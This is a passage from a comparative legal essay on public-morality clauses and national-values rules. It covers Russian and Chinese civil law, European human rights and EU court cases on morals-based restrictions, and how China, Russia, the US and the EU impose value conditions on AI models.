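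Cheng and Liu disagree less than it first appears. Cheng is mainly concerned with a clause that voids contracts and wills, and wants judges to use it sparingly. Liu is more concerned with judges who apply official values in every part of the law, including rules on when one person must compensate another. That wider use is riskier than voiding a mining contract, which costs the parties the benefit of a bargain, because a court that creates a duty after a murder makes the defendant pay for failing to do something that no statute clearly required.

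### Russia's article 169

Russia's morality clause has a narrower test than China's but has carried a harsher penalty. Article 169 of the Civil Code voids a transaction whose purpose was knowingly contrary to "the foundations of legal order or morality". A similar provision in the Soviet Russian code of 1964 let the state confiscate what the parties had exchanged in transactions against the interests of the socialist state and society. The post-Soviet code at first kept confiscation as a regular consequence for parties who acted intentionally. Since 2013 the parties have normally had to return what they received, and a court can order confiscation only where the law provides for it.

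The risk of confiscation made the clause's vagueness serious, especially when the tax authorities brought the claim. An oil refinery in Ufa complained to the Constitutional Court that article 169 was too uncertain. The court rejected the complaint in ruling 226-O of 8 June 2004. It accepted that "foundations of legal order" and "morality" were evaluative concepts whose meaning depends on how people and courts interpret them, but considered them definite enough for courts to apply uniformly.

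The court relied mainly on the word "purpose". The parties must have sought a result that was knowingly and obviously contrary to the foundations of legal order and morality, so breaking the law or a moral rule is not enough. A judge must establish this purpose from all the circumstances, including the nature of the violation and its consequences. This requirement protects people who did not realise that their contract was objectionable. It does less to explain what morality requires, because a judge still has to decide what morality requires before asking whether the parties knowingly opposed it.

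Russia's Supreme Court gave more concrete guidance on article 169 in 2015. Its examples included deals in prohibited weapons or drugs, literature that promotes war or ethnic hatred, forged documents or securities, and transactions that violate the foundations of relations between parents and children. Tax evasion alone does not bring a transaction under the article. Most of the court's examples involve conduct that other laws already prohibit, so morality has a smaller independent role here than in the Chinese cases on wills.

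### The values in Decree 809

Russia's Presidential Decree No. 809 of 9 November 2022 describes traditional values as moral guidelines passed down from generation to generation. It lists them as life, dignity, human rights and freedoms, patriotism, civic-mindedness, service to the Fatherland and responsibility for its fate, high moral ideals, a strong family, creative labour, the priority of the spiritual over the material, humanism, mercy, justice, collectivism, mutual aid and mutual respect, historical memory and the continuity of generations, and the unity of the peoples of Russia. The threats it names include extremist organisations, some mass media, and the actions of the United States and other unfriendly states.

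Some of these values can easily conflict. A conscientious objector to military service might appeal to human rights and freedoms, while an official might appeal to service to the Fatherland. The decree ranks the spiritual above the material but gives no general order of priority. The Chinese list has the same problem, but Chinese judges have official guidance on how to balance the values.

The decree is a planning document for state policy, and article 169 does not refer to it. The Supreme Court issued its guidance in 2015, seven years before the decree. There is little evidence on whether civil judges now use the decree's list of values to decide what morality means under article 169, and there is no Russian equivalent of the Chinese collections of judgments. We therefore cannot assume that Russian judges use the list the way Chinese judges use the core socialist values.

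The clearest examples come from film licensing, where officials rather than judges decide first. Russian cinemas can show a film only if the Ministry of Culture has issued it a distribution certificate. In August 2023, when asked about *Barbie* and *Oppenheimer*, the ministry replied that neither film served the goal of preserving and strengthening traditional values. The American studios had already stopped releasing films in Russia, so this was not an ordinary refusal of a licence. The reply still shows that the ministry was prepared to apply the list to particular works, although it did not say which value either film offended.

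A law signed in July 2025 turned this position into an explicit rule. Since 1 March 2026, the ministry has been able to refuse a certificate to a film that discredits traditional values or promotes their rejection, and the restrictions also cover online services. The ministry could already block films before the list existed. In January 2018, nearly five years before the decree, it withdrew the certificate for the British comedy *The Death of Stalin* two days before the planned release. The new rule gives officials a broader ground for such decisions, but too few decisions have been published so far to show how they distinguish a film that discredits family life from one that portrays an unhappy family.

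## What limits have European courts set on appeals to public morality?

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, people whose government has restricted their speech to protect morals, for example by rejecting a film for offending national values, can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg once the national courts have turned them down. The government must then justify the restriction. The judges review its reasons rather than decide for themselves what is moral, and how closely they review them has varied a great deal.

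### The margin of appreciation

The Court set out its approach in a case about *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish guide for schoolchildren that included 26 pages on sex. Richard Handyside, a London publisher, planned to sell an English edition from April 1971. After newspapers described the contents, the police seized about 1,200 of the 20,000 copies. A magistrates' court convicted Handyside under the Obscene Publications Acts, which covered material that tended to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers. It fined him £50 and ordered the seized books destroyed.

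He appealed in London, where the court heard seven expert witnesses for the prosecution and nine for him. The court accepted that much of the book was accurate and useful, but it upheld the conviction. It objected, for example, that one passage told children not to feel guilty about smoking pot without mentioning that this was illegal, and that another suggested they might get "some good ideas" from pornography.

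In *Handyside* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights asked in turn whether the restriction had a basis in law, whether it pursued an aim that the Convention recognises, such as the protection of morals, and whether it was "necessary in a democratic society". A necessary restriction need not be indispensable, but it must be more than useful or reasonable. It must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to its aim, and the authorities must give relevant and sufficient reasons for it.

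The main dispute was over who should judge necessity. Some members of the European Commission of Human Rights, which examined complaints before the Court did, wanted the judges to read the book and decide for themselves. The judges declined. They found no "uniform European conception of morals" in the laws of the member states, and noted that opinions were changing quickly. They thought national authorities were better placed to assess what morals required because of their "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries". States therefore have a margin of appreciation, a degree of latitude in deciding whether a restriction is needed, which they exercise under the Court's supervision.

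The judges decided the case on the margin of appreciation. Handyside pointed out that the book circulated freely in most of the Convention's member states and that a Scottish court had acquitted a bookseller who sold it. The judges replied that the Convention allows states to restrict speech but never obliges them to, so tolerance in one place does not prove that a restriction is unnecessary in another. They gave particular weight to the age of the readers, who were twelve to eighteen. They voted thirteen to one that there was no violation of free expression.

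Handyside also suspected that the authorities really wanted to silence him because they disliked his politics. The Court noted that they later let him sell a revised edition that toned down several passages on sex but kept the attacks on adult authority, which is hard to reconcile with a political motive.

Although Handyside lost, the judges said that freedom of expression protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb" the state or any part of the population, and later applicants have relied on this. Foster, in *Fifty years after Handyside*, thinks the prosecution revealed much about the British establishment's morals at the time. Those morals changed without an order from the Strasbourg court, and according to EachOther's *The Little Red Schoolbook*, an uncensored edition of the book came out in Britain in 2014.

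### Religious figures in a clothing advertisement

For about two weeks in autumn 2012, twenty billboards in Vilnius advertised a designer's clothes with pictures of a tattooed man in jeans and a woman in a white dress, both with haloes. The captions included "Jesus, what trousers!" and "Dear Mary, what a dress!" Lithuania's consumer protection authority received four telephone complaints and one from a law firm. It consulted a panel of advertising specialists, who voted five to two against the advertisements. It also consulted the Catholic bishops, who had heard from about a hundred offended people. It then fined the company, Sekmadienis, about 580 euros for advertising that violated public morals. The Lithuanian courts upheld the fine.

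The government argued that public morals in Lithuania were closely tied to Christianity. More than 77 per cent of residents had identified as Roman Catholic in the 2011 census, and the Church had helped to resist Soviet occupation. Some of the hoardings stood near the cathedral, where believers could hardly avoid seeing them.

In *Case of Sekmadienis Ltd. v. Lithuania* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states have more latitude over advertising than over political speech, and that no legislature could list every act that violates public morals. It doubted that the company could have foreseen how Lithuanian courts would apply the phrase to religious symbols, especially because Lithuania added an explicit ban on "contempt for religious symbols" while the case was under way. But it did not decide that point, and ruled unanimously for the company because the fine was not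 necessary.

The Lithuanian authorities had said that the use of the symbols was "inappropriate" and distorted their meaning. The Strasbourg judges found such statements "declarative and vague". The authorities had not answered the company's argument that "Jesus!" and "Mary!" are everyday exclamations in Lithuanian, or explained why a way of life incompatible with religious principles must also offend public morals. They spoke of "religious people" in general but had consulted only the Catholic Church. The judges cited the United Nations Human Rights Committee's view that states may not rely exclusively on a single tradition when they limit rights on moral grounds.

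The census figures did not persuade the judges either, who would not assume that everyone who identifies as Christian would find the advertisements offensive. The government had offered no evidence of this. Colombia's Constitutional Court had made a similar assumption about its country's Catholic majority.

Judge De Gaetano wrote separately to stress that the ruling rested on the very narrow ground that the authorities had given insufficient reasons. Milkaite (2018) also takes the main issue to be whether they had explained their decision. But the judges added that even if most Lithuanians had been offended, a minority's use of its rights could not depend on the majority's acceptance. A better-drafted decision might therefore not have been enough to uphold the fine, and a good opinion survey would have strengthened the government's case without necessarily winning it.

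### Russia's ban on "propaganda"

In the Lithuanian case, nobody knew what most people thought, but in a Russian case decided seven months earlier, the government said that the majority firmly supported its position. Nikolay Bayev had stood outside a secondary school in Ryazan in 2009 with banners that read "Homosexuality is normal" and "I am proud of my homosexuality". In 2012 two other activists held similar banners outside a children's library in Arkhangelsk, and one of them did so again outside the city administration in St Petersburg. Russian courts fined them between about 34 and 130 euros each time, under regional laws against promoting homosexuality among minors. A federal ban followed in 2013.

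In *Case of Bayev and Others v. Russia* (2017), the Russian government argued that open displays of homosexuality offended the religious and non-religious majority of Russians and made it harder to instil traditional family values. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this argument by six votes to one. The court usually gives states wide latitude on sensitive moral questions, but it saw a clear European consensus that people may openly identify as gay and campaign for their rights. It also found that the government had failed to show how such speech would harm traditional families.

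The judges did not dispute that most Russians disapproved of homosexuality. They said that popular sentiment can matter when a state relies on morals, but a government cannot use it to narrow Convention rights. They compared hostility towards a sexual minority with hostility towards people of another race, and held that neither justifies unequal treatment. In the English and Lithuanian cases, the Court had accepted that the authorities were protecting morals and asked whether they had gone too far. Here it held that the laws did not serve to protect morals.

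The government's other main argument was that minors might be drawn into a "homosexual lifestyle". The government could not explain how this would happen, let alone produce scientific evidence. Russia's own Constitutional Court had conceded in 2014 that the effect on a child's later life had "not been proven beyond doubt", but it allowed the legislature to presume a threat, while the Strasbourg judges wanted evidence of one.

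The Strasbourg judges also doubted that speakers could obey the ban. The Constitutional Court had said that neutral information remained lawful, but the judges observed that failing to express disapproval can look like approval. The Russian authorities had treated the statement "Homosexuality is natural" as promotion. A developer who had to remove promotion from a chatbot's answers while keeping neutral information would face the same difficulty.

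### A film title as a trade mark

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, has given the most detailed account of how to find out what the public considers immoral. Its case concerned a clause that works much like a good morals clause. EU law bars the registration of trade marks that are contrary to "accepted principles of morality" but does not punish anyone for using them.

In 2015 the company Constantin Film applied to register "Fack Ju Göhte", the title of its hit school comedy, as a trade mark for goods ranging from soap to beer. The title is an English insult directed at the poet Goethe, spelled as a German speaker might pronounce it. The EU's trade mark office refused. The General Court, the EU's lower court, agreed that the phrase was inherently vulgar, and said that the mark could still shock the public even though the film had drawn a large audience.

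In *Constantin Film Produktion v EUIPO* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union set aside the EU trade mark office's refusal to register the film title *Fack Ju Göhte* and the General Court judgment upholding that refusal. It defined accepted principles of morality as the fundamental values and standards to which a society adheres at a given time. Examiners must determine these from the prevailing social consensus, while taking account of cultural, religious and philosophical diversity. They cannot refuse a sign merely because it is in bad taste. They must consider how a reasonable person with average sensitivity and tolerance would see the sign in its context. To do so, they may look at legislation, official practice, public opinion and earlier reactions to the sign.

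Almost 7.4 million people in Germany had seen the film, and its title had caused no apparent controversy. A film's success is an indication, though not proof, that the public accepts its title. The authorities had let young people see the film under that name, and the Goethe Institute, Germany's cultural institute, used it for teaching. The judges added that people may be less sensitive to a swear word in a foreign language than in their own. The office had to show that the German-speaking public would find the mark immoral, but it had put forward no concrete evidence.

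The reasonable person in this test is imaginary, like the fair and just thinker in the German decency formula. But an applicant can now present evidence of how real people behave, and the official has to explain why that evidence does not count.

### How far evidence of public opinion goes

Evidence of public attitudes helped the film company, but the hostility of most Russians was not enough to justify the ban on propaganda. Such evidence can therefore defeat a restriction, but the courts require further reasons to uphold one. This makes sense if the purpose of free expression is to protect unpopular speakers, because a film title that millions of people have enjoyed needs little protection.

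The trade mark test would help an applicant less if most people really found the sign immoral. The judges in Luxembourg required the trade mark office to take freedom of expression into account, but they did not have to decide what happens when that freedom conflicts with a genuine consensus. The Strasbourg court resolves that conflict by protecting minorities, at least for speech about a person's own identity.

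None of the courts required an opinion poll. In the English case, the experts disagreed, but the Court still deferred to the national judges, who had heard the experts and explained which passages might harm children. An official who followed this example would have to identify the objectionable part of a text, say whom it might harm and how, and answer the speaker's objections. Showing that the text conflicts with a value on an official list would not be enough.

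### The case for leaving morality to national democracies

The strongest argument for national control, which the Court gave in 1976, is that national authorities know their country's moral views better than a foreign judge does. Legislators, unlike the judges in Strasbourg, also answer to voters.

Judge Dedov, who dissented in the Russian case, thought the majority had forgotten this. He saw the case as a conflict between the activists' freedom of expression and the private life of children, whose parents had a right to bring them up according to their own convictions. He thought the Court should have balanced the two and given the state wide latitude. He also complained that the Court had done no comparative research, and recalled that it had earlier allowed Italy to keep minority positions on embryos and traditional values. His complaint about the research was fair, because the majority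 supported its claim of a European consensus by citing one of the Court's own earlier judgments.

The democratic argument is weaker when a law restricts the debate that might change it, because voters cannot easily reconsider a moral rule if those who object to it are not allowed to explain why in public. The Russian activists complained that the authorities had used the ban to punish protest against it.

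A recent case against Hungary tested the argument within the EU. A 2021 Hungarian law restricted minors' access to content that portrayed or promoted homosexuality or gender reassignment. Slootmaeckers notes in *The European Court of Justice's Hungary judgement* that the law's title associated these subjects with paedophilia. According to Lobina and Martínez (2026), the European Commission brought the case, and the European Parliament and 16 member states intervened in its support.

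The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Values of the European Union* (2026), a summary of the judgment of 21 April, explains that member states have some latitude in deciding which content may harm minors' moral development, but must not discriminate on grounds of sex or sexual orientation when they use it. Hungary had assumed that any portrayal of this kind was harmful, whatever its content, and could not rely on its national identity to defend the law. For the first time, the judges also found a separate breach of article 2 of the EU treaty, which lists the Union's founding values.

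The EU was also enforcing a declared list of values, and words such as "dignity" and "pluralism" are as open to interpretation as "good morals". This gives the judges in Luxembourg considerable power over national legislatures. But they applied the list to a government, not to publishers or developers, and the result was fewer restrictions on what people may publish.

### States outside the Convention

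The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Court, expelled Russia in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention on 16 September. Less than two months later, President Putin signed the decree that lists Russia's traditional values. China does not belong to the Council of Europe and has never been a party to the Convention. If either state penalises a developer under its AI rules for a model's answers, the developer therefore cannot ask the Court whether the penalty was necessary.

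The practical loss for Russian speakers is smaller than it seems, because the government often did not comply with the Court's rulings. Leonard reports in *European Human Rights Court Rules Against Russia on “Homosexual Propaganda” Laws* that the Russian parliament authorised the state to ignore them in 2015. At the end of 2016, the Council of Europe was still pressing Russia to carry out a 2010 judgment on gay rights events. A Russian developer can still turn to Russia's Constitutional Court, but that court upheld the propaganda ban.

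## Which laws require AI models to follow national values?

China requires every generative AI service offered to its public to uphold the core socialist values. Russia's law of July 2026 instead makes conformity with traditional values a condition of an optional official status that brings state support. Before passing the law, legislators dropped the part of an early draft that commentators had described as a restriction on foreign models.

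### China's Interim Measures

The main Chinese rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. According to the translation in Digital Policy Alert's *China*, the Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in China. A company that offers its model through a programming interface also counts as a provider. The Measures do not cover research or internal use. For news, publishing, film and the arts, any separate government rules take precedence.

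Article 4 contains the national-values duty. It opens by requiring anyone who provides or uses such a service to obey the law and "respect social morality and ethics". The first item requires generated content to "adhere to core socialist values". The same item prohibits content that subverts state power, undermines the socialist system, endangers national security, damages the national image, promotes separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also prohibits content involving terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, or false and harmful information. The other items cover discrimination, intellectual property and fair competition, the rights of other people, and transparency and accuracy.

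The first item combines a duty to avoid certain content with a duty to promote certain values. The prohibitions resemble a good morals clause, and "damages the national image" is hardly more precise than "offends good morals". The duty to adhere to the values goes further. Suppose a student asks a chatbot to compare how several countries choose their leaders, and it gives an accurate summary without recommending any system. The answer breaks none of the prohibitions, but an official could still object that it does not uphold the values, and Article 4 does not settle whether a neutral answer is enough.

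The Measures also leave some doubt about whether the duty applies to the model or only to its answers. In the chapter on China in *"That Violates My Policies"* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi, 2025), Ge Chen, a law professor at Durham University, argues that developers have to build the state's ideological standards into every stage of a model's development, including the selection of training data, and calls the result preemptive censorship.

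This goes somewhat beyond the wording of article 4. Its sentence on core socialist values concerns generated content, and its item that mentions training data and algorithm design is about preventing discrimination. The separate article on training data requires lawful sources and effective measures to improve accuracy, objectivity and diversity, but does not mention core socialist values.

Other articles support Chen's conclusion in practice. Article 8 requires developers who use people to label data to write clear labelling rules that comply with the Measures. Those rules can shape fine-tuning, for example by specifying which of two answers workers should prefer. Under article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, report it to the authorities and take steps such as retraining the model. A provider that relied only on an output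 filter might therefore have to change the model after a violation.

Providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file information about their algorithms with the authorities. Inspectors can require any provider to explain the source and amount of its training data, how workers labelled the data and how the algorithm works. Users can complain to the provider or directly to the authorities.

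### Sanctions and interpretation in China

Under Article 21 of the Measures, the authorities penalise violations under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. If those laws contain no penalty for a violation, the authorities can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. A violation that is also a crime can lead to prosecution.

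A prosecutor still needs a criminal provision that covers the conduct, so the reference to crime does not make every unsatisfactory answer an offence. But even a suspension is much more severe than a court's refusal to enforce one contract, because it cuts off all of the chatbot's users, including those who never asked about politics or morality.

The Measures give supervision to several government bodies, including those responsible for the internet, education, industry, public security and the press. These authorities initially decide whether content upholds the values, and a provider can in principle challenge an administrative penalty in court. Chen considers court review a weak safeguard because Chinese courts are politically subordinate to the Communist Party and do not apply the constitution's guarantee of free speech. Chen also reports that officials interpret "public order" and "social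 morality" broadly, which gives them wide discretion over what to penalise.

Under Article 20 of the Measures, if a service from abroad violates Chinese rules, the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, notifies the relevant institutions so that they can take "technical measures and other necessary measures". The article does not ban foreign services, but Chen describes the combined effect of content rules, cybersecurity oversight and ideological control as a de facto ban on most foreign models, including ChatGPT.

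### Chinese rules before and after 2023

Regulators applied official values to software that selects what people see before they applied them, in 2023, to software that writes answers. In 2021, several government departments issued guidelines that called for the use of algorithms to follow the core socialist values and the "correct political direction" in order to spread "positive energy". Rules on recommendation algorithms followed in March 2022, and rules on synthetic media, such as realistic fake video, in January 2023.

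In March 2025 China issued measures on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect that September. Labels make generated material easier to identify after someone copies it from a chatbot to another site, but the measures do not add to the list of values. China also amended its Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026, adding a provision on AI and raising some fines. The amendment matters for the Interim Measures because their article 21 relies on that law for penalties.

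In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration proposed rules for chatbots that imitate a human personality. It asked providers to use training data consistent with the core socialist values and traditional Chinese culture. The draft was more explicit than article 4 because it applied the values to a model's training data as well as its output.

### How Russia's law came about

Russia's Ministry of Digital Development opened a consultation on a draft law on 18 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Russia* (2026). The government sent a much-revised bill to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on 25 June. The Duma passed it in three readings on 7 and 8 July, and the upper house approved it on 17 July, the state broadcaster Vesti (2026) reported. President Putin signed it on 26 July, and the official legal portal published it the same day. It is Federal Law No. 243-FZ, according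 to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

The first draft was much stricter. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists what legislators removed: a ban on cross-border AI, a further category of "trusted" models, liability rules, and rules on copyright in works made with AI. A presidential council on civil legislation had warned that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. Companies also objected, but legislators kept the reference to traditional values.

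The final law has 13 articles and leaves most of the detail to the government. It covers large foundation models, which it defines as software that learns from data and performs intellectual tasks about as well as people or better. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a model must also have at least one billion parameters, be usable for many tasks, and serve as a basis for other software.

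One billion parameters is a low threshold, since Denuo observes that businesses already use models with three billion or more. The definition covers YandexGPT and Sberbank's GigaChat, as well as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. It excludes programs that only recommend films, however many parameters they have, because they do not perform a wide range of tasks.

### Sovereign and national models

The law creates two official statuses, "sovereign" and "national", which only a Russian company can obtain for its model. The Russian state, a regional or local authority, or a Russian citizen without another nationality must control more than half of the company's votes, so foreign investors can still take a minority share. The developer must process users' requests and store data in data centres in Russia that belong to a Russian entity.

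The two statuses differ mainly in where the technology may come from. The developer of a sovereign model must be a Russian company that controls every stage of the model's development and can reproduce the whole process, including training. The developer of a national model can use foreign components if they have an open-source licence, but must determine the model's essential characteristics itself.

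Under draft regulations the ministry announced on 27 November 2026, the developer of a national model would also have to be free to keep training it, even if this changed what the model can do. The financial news agency Prime (2026) reported the drafts and said the ministry had prepared them with the industry and opened them for public discussion.

An industry source told the Russian outlet RBC in June that Sberbank's model met the criteria for sovereign status and Yandex's model met those for national status, according to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026). The magazine Profile (2026) reported that digital development minister Maksut Shadaev expects Russia to register at least two sovereign models and several national ones in spring 2027.

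Both kinds of model must conform to Russian legislation and to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", a phrase from Decree 809. The government decides how to confirm that they do. Under draft rules reported by the independent channel TV Rain (2026) on 30 November, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would examine the models at the federal government's expense. Only developers seeking one of the statuses would have to submit their models.

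Under the open-source rule, a Russian company could adapt a Chinese model, train it further and submit it for examination against Russia's traditional values. Denuo mentions that Russian businesses build on the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek, whose developers must uphold the core socialist values in the services they offer the Chinese public. The law does not treat a model's foreign origin as proof of foreign values, provided that the Russian developer can control and change the model.

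### "Respect" and conformity

The law requires AI models to conform to traditional values to hold either of the two statuses. It also makes "consideration and respect for traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" a general principle of AI regulation. Meduza lists this principle alongside technological independence, security, human rights and freedoms, and respect for human free will.

The general principle applies more widely than the conformity requirement, but its effect is less definite. The government can use it to justify new regulations, and a lawyer might cite it in a dispute over what the law means. It does not require developers of ordinary models to pass an examination. Developers who fail to meet the conformity requirement do not obtain the status.

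Deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko said more broadly that AI models must fully correspond to Russian law and traditional values. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) also quotes him as saying it was important "to give Russian AI its own color". Someone who read only the first remark could easily conclude that every model used in Russia needs approval.

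"Conform" could mean that a model must avoid contradicting the values or that it must actively express them. If a woman asks whether she should give up her career to have a third child, a model that sets out her options without favouring any of them would meet the first requirement but not the second, because it would not promote a "strong family", one of the values in the decree. The law lets the government decide which kind of answer to accept.

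### State support and reserved uses

The law relies mainly on rewards. According to *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026), developers of sovereign and national models can receive financial, property, guarantee and information support. They will also be able to train models on state data, except for personal data and legally protected secrets. Under the November drafts, they could request data not yet in the state's catalogues.

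Developers of the two kinds of model can also train them on lawfully obtained copies of works, or on works freely available to the public, without the copyright owner's permission. Denuo assumes they will not have to pay. This could be worth more than a grant to a company that needs millions of books, articles and images, and it gives the company a strong commercial reason to have its model examined for moral conformity.

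In August the radio station Business FM (2026), citing the newspaper *Vedomosti*, reported that the examination would be voluntary and that a positive result would give access to state support, including public procurement. The examination will be voluntary in practice only if developers can do without those benefits.

The government can add pressure by specifying cases in which only sovereign or national models are permitted. The explanatory note to the bill mentions sensitive areas such as state information systems, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the eventual list could be longer. Shadaev has said that approved models should have priority in education, health care, public administration and critical infrastructure. Priority is weaker than an exclusive right, because a school that gives approved models priority may still be able to buy others.

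If the government reserved much of the economy for approved models, developers would have little choice but to seek approval. A company that sells software to hospitals could lawfully offer an unapproved model, but it would have no customers if hospitals could not use it. The conformity requirement would then work much like a licence, though only for the reserved uses.

The law has not yet reached that point, because its provisions take effect in stages:

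- **1 September 2026.** The general provisions came into force.
- **1 March 2027.** The provisions on the two statuses, the developers' duties, the copyright exception and the government's power to reserve uses take effect. The ministry also plans to bring its main regulations into force on this date.
- **1 September 2032.** A transition period ends. Until then, systems that already used a large model on 1 March 2027 can keep it even if the government reserves that use, provided that they process and store their data in Russia.

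So no model can hold either status before March 2027. A public body that installed an unapproved model in 2026 could keep using it for more than five years after that, regardless of its values, as long as the data stayed in the country.

### What happens to foreign models in Russia

The law does not ban foreign models, and the government can restrict them only indirectly, by reserving particular uses (Thotahewage and Tarasenko). Other laws create risks for users of foreign models. For example, sending personal data to a model abroad may count as a cross-border transfer that the user has to report to the authorities, and Russians' personal data must first be collected in a database in Russia.

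Some provisions apply to foreign models. The law covers making a large model available to users in Russia, the technology news site CNews (2026) reported. Providers must tell users who owns the rights to the material they generate and on what terms they can use and save it. They must also let users add a warning that AI produced an image, video or recording. These provisions don't require providers to show that their models share Russia's traditional values.

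The confusion is understandable because the March draft did contain a ban on cross-border AI. In May, Varfolomeeva, an analyst of Russian information operations, described the draft in *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security Logic* (2026) as a proposal to restrict foreign systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. That description does not apply to the law signed in July.

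Varfolomeeva argues more broadly that Russia treats values as a matter of national security. Its 2014 military doctrine listed information activity that undermines "historical, spiritual and patriotic traditions" as a threat. In 2024 the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, said that GigaChat and ChatGPT had different understandings of good and evil. TV Rain reported that Putin later said that a model trained on "foreign values" imperceptibly passes them on to people, and that Russia must therefore control the behaviour of its own foundation models.

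This argument explains why the conformity requirement survived, but it does not fit the final law very well. If foreign models quietly change what Russians believe, one would expect the government to examine those models first. Instead, it will examine Russian models whose developers want support, and people can still use foreign models for everything the government has not reserved. The law is easier to understand as an industrial policy with a moral condition. The government wants Russian companies to compete, and it wants the models it pays for to reflect its values.

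Russia regulates films more strictly than AI models. Cinemas cannot show a film without a certificate from the culture ministry, but an AI model needs no equivalent certificate to operate. If a model fails the examination, its developer loses benefits and access to reserved markets but can still offer it elsewhere.

According to sl.legal, the law provides for liability, but the authorities have not yet set the penalties. Developers of approved models must also take security measures, write operating rules and keep technical documentation, so future penalties may concern these duties as much as the values. For now, the most definite consequence of not conforming is that the developer does not receive the status.

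### Kazakhstan and Vietnam

Other recent AI laws in the region put more emphasis on risk. Kazakhstan's president signed a Law on Artificial Intelligence on 17 November 2025, which took effect on 18 January 2026. According to PwC's *The President signed the Law “On Artificial Intelligence”*, the law sets requirements for safety, transparency and accountability, and permits AI systems only if they comply with rules on data protection and confidentiality.

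Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol commented on the adoption of the AI law in Russia* (2026) notes that Kazakhstan and Vietnam both classify AI by its degree of risk. Russia's law also endorses a risk-based approach, but it contains no grades of risk, no general rules for assessing them and no rules on who pays for damage. A Russian developer therefore knows that its model must conform to traditional values to obtain a status, but not how risky the model is under the law.

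### The American order on "woke AI"

The United States sets a values condition on the AI models its federal government buys. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

The first principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete. The second requires it to be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

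The order does not apply to models that companies sell only to private customers, and it states that the government should be hesitant to regulate how those models work. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Since then the principles have applied mainly through individual contracts. A vendor that breaks a contract term based on them and fails to correct the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

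Both the American order and the Russian law use access to government business to influence how developers build their models. The American condition covers only what federal agencies buy, while Russia's government may also be able to reserve uses outside the state. The order also differs in content, since it does not require models to express a list of national virtues, and the neutrality it requires at least sounds like the opposite of official ideology.

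But someone has to decide which answers are neutral. The administration has already taken a position in a political dispute by naming DEI as its example of dogma. A vendor whose model explains the case for diversity programmes would want to know whether an agency will regard this as information or manipulation. The guidance reduces the problem by letting vendors show compliance largely through documents, such as a description of how they developed the model, so agencies don't have to judge every answer.

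### Fundamental rights in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also refers to values, but it uses fundamental rights to make them specific. Article 1 sets the goal of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, with a high level of protection for health, safety and the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. The Charter lists rights such as free expression, privacy and non-discrimination, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what they mean.

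Most of the Act's duties depend on how people use a system and how much harm it could do. It bans practices such as certain kinds of manipulation and social scoring, and it sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, for example in recruitment or education. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include harm to fundamental rights.

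None of these duties requires a chatbot to praise democracy or the EU. A provider must prevent certain harms to people, but people who criticise the Charter can still use its model. Deciding whether an output harms dignity or equality also requires a moral judgment, and reducing such risks will change how a model answers some questions. However, an official who objects to an answer must connect it to a risk or a right, and cannot object only because it fails to promote a European value.

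### The duties compared

The table compares the four measures. It describes the Russian law as it will operate from March 2027.

| Measure | Who is bound | Avoid or promote | Where the values are listed | Who interprets them | Penalty or reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures (2023) | Providers of generative AI services to the public in China; article 4 also covers users | Both: avoid prohibited content and uphold official values | The party's twelve core socialist values; article 4 lists the prohibited content | The Cyberspace Administration and other authorities, with limited review by courts | Warning, order to correct, suspension, or penalties under other laws |
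| Russia, Law No. 243-FZ (2026) | Developers that want sovereign or national status | "Conform", which could mean either | Decree 809 | The government, which sets the procedure; under the draft rules, a state institute examines the model | State support, data, a copyright exception and access to reserved uses; no specific penalties yet |
| United States, Executive Order 14319 (2025) | Vendors of large language models to federal agencies | Both: avoid ideological bias and give truthful answers | Two principles in the order itself | Purchasing agencies, following guidance from the budget office | Federal contracts; a vendor in breach can lose the contract and pay removal costs |
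| EU, AI Act (2024) | Mainly providers and professional users of AI systems, and providers of general-purpose models | Mainly avoid harm to health, safety and rights | The Charter of Fundamental Rights | The European Commission and national authorities, subject to the courts | Fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, whichever is higher for large companies |

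## How does testing a model differ from judging a case?

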